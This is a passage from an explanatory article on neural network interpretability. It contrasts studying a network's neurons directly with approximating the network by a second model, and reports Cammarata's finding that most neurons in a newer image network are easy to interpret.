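Other researchers still hope to understand the mechanisms inside a network. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, distinguishes two approaches in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Researchers can study a network's own neurons and circuits, or train a second model to approximate the network in a form that is easier to study. The second approach became popular because single neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks that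 most neurons are understandable and favours studying them directly.

Research of the second type looks rather like fitting a surrogate, although the second model imitates the network's internal activity as well as its outputs. Direct study of neurons better fits the strict sense of "interpretability", because neurons are part of the computation, but descriptions of them can still be wrong. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to describe neurons in a language model, then tested the descriptions in several ways, including whether they could predict when a neuron would respond.

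Cammarata's findings on image networks come closest to connecting the two usages. Researchers found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of an older network, InceptionV1. In a network with a newer architecture but the same size and training data, Cammarata judged 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. The essay presents this as part of a working hypothesis, and how easy a neuron seems to interpret depends partly on the observer. If the hypothesis holds up, developers could make a network easier to read by changing its design, which is what Rudin means by building an interpretable model.
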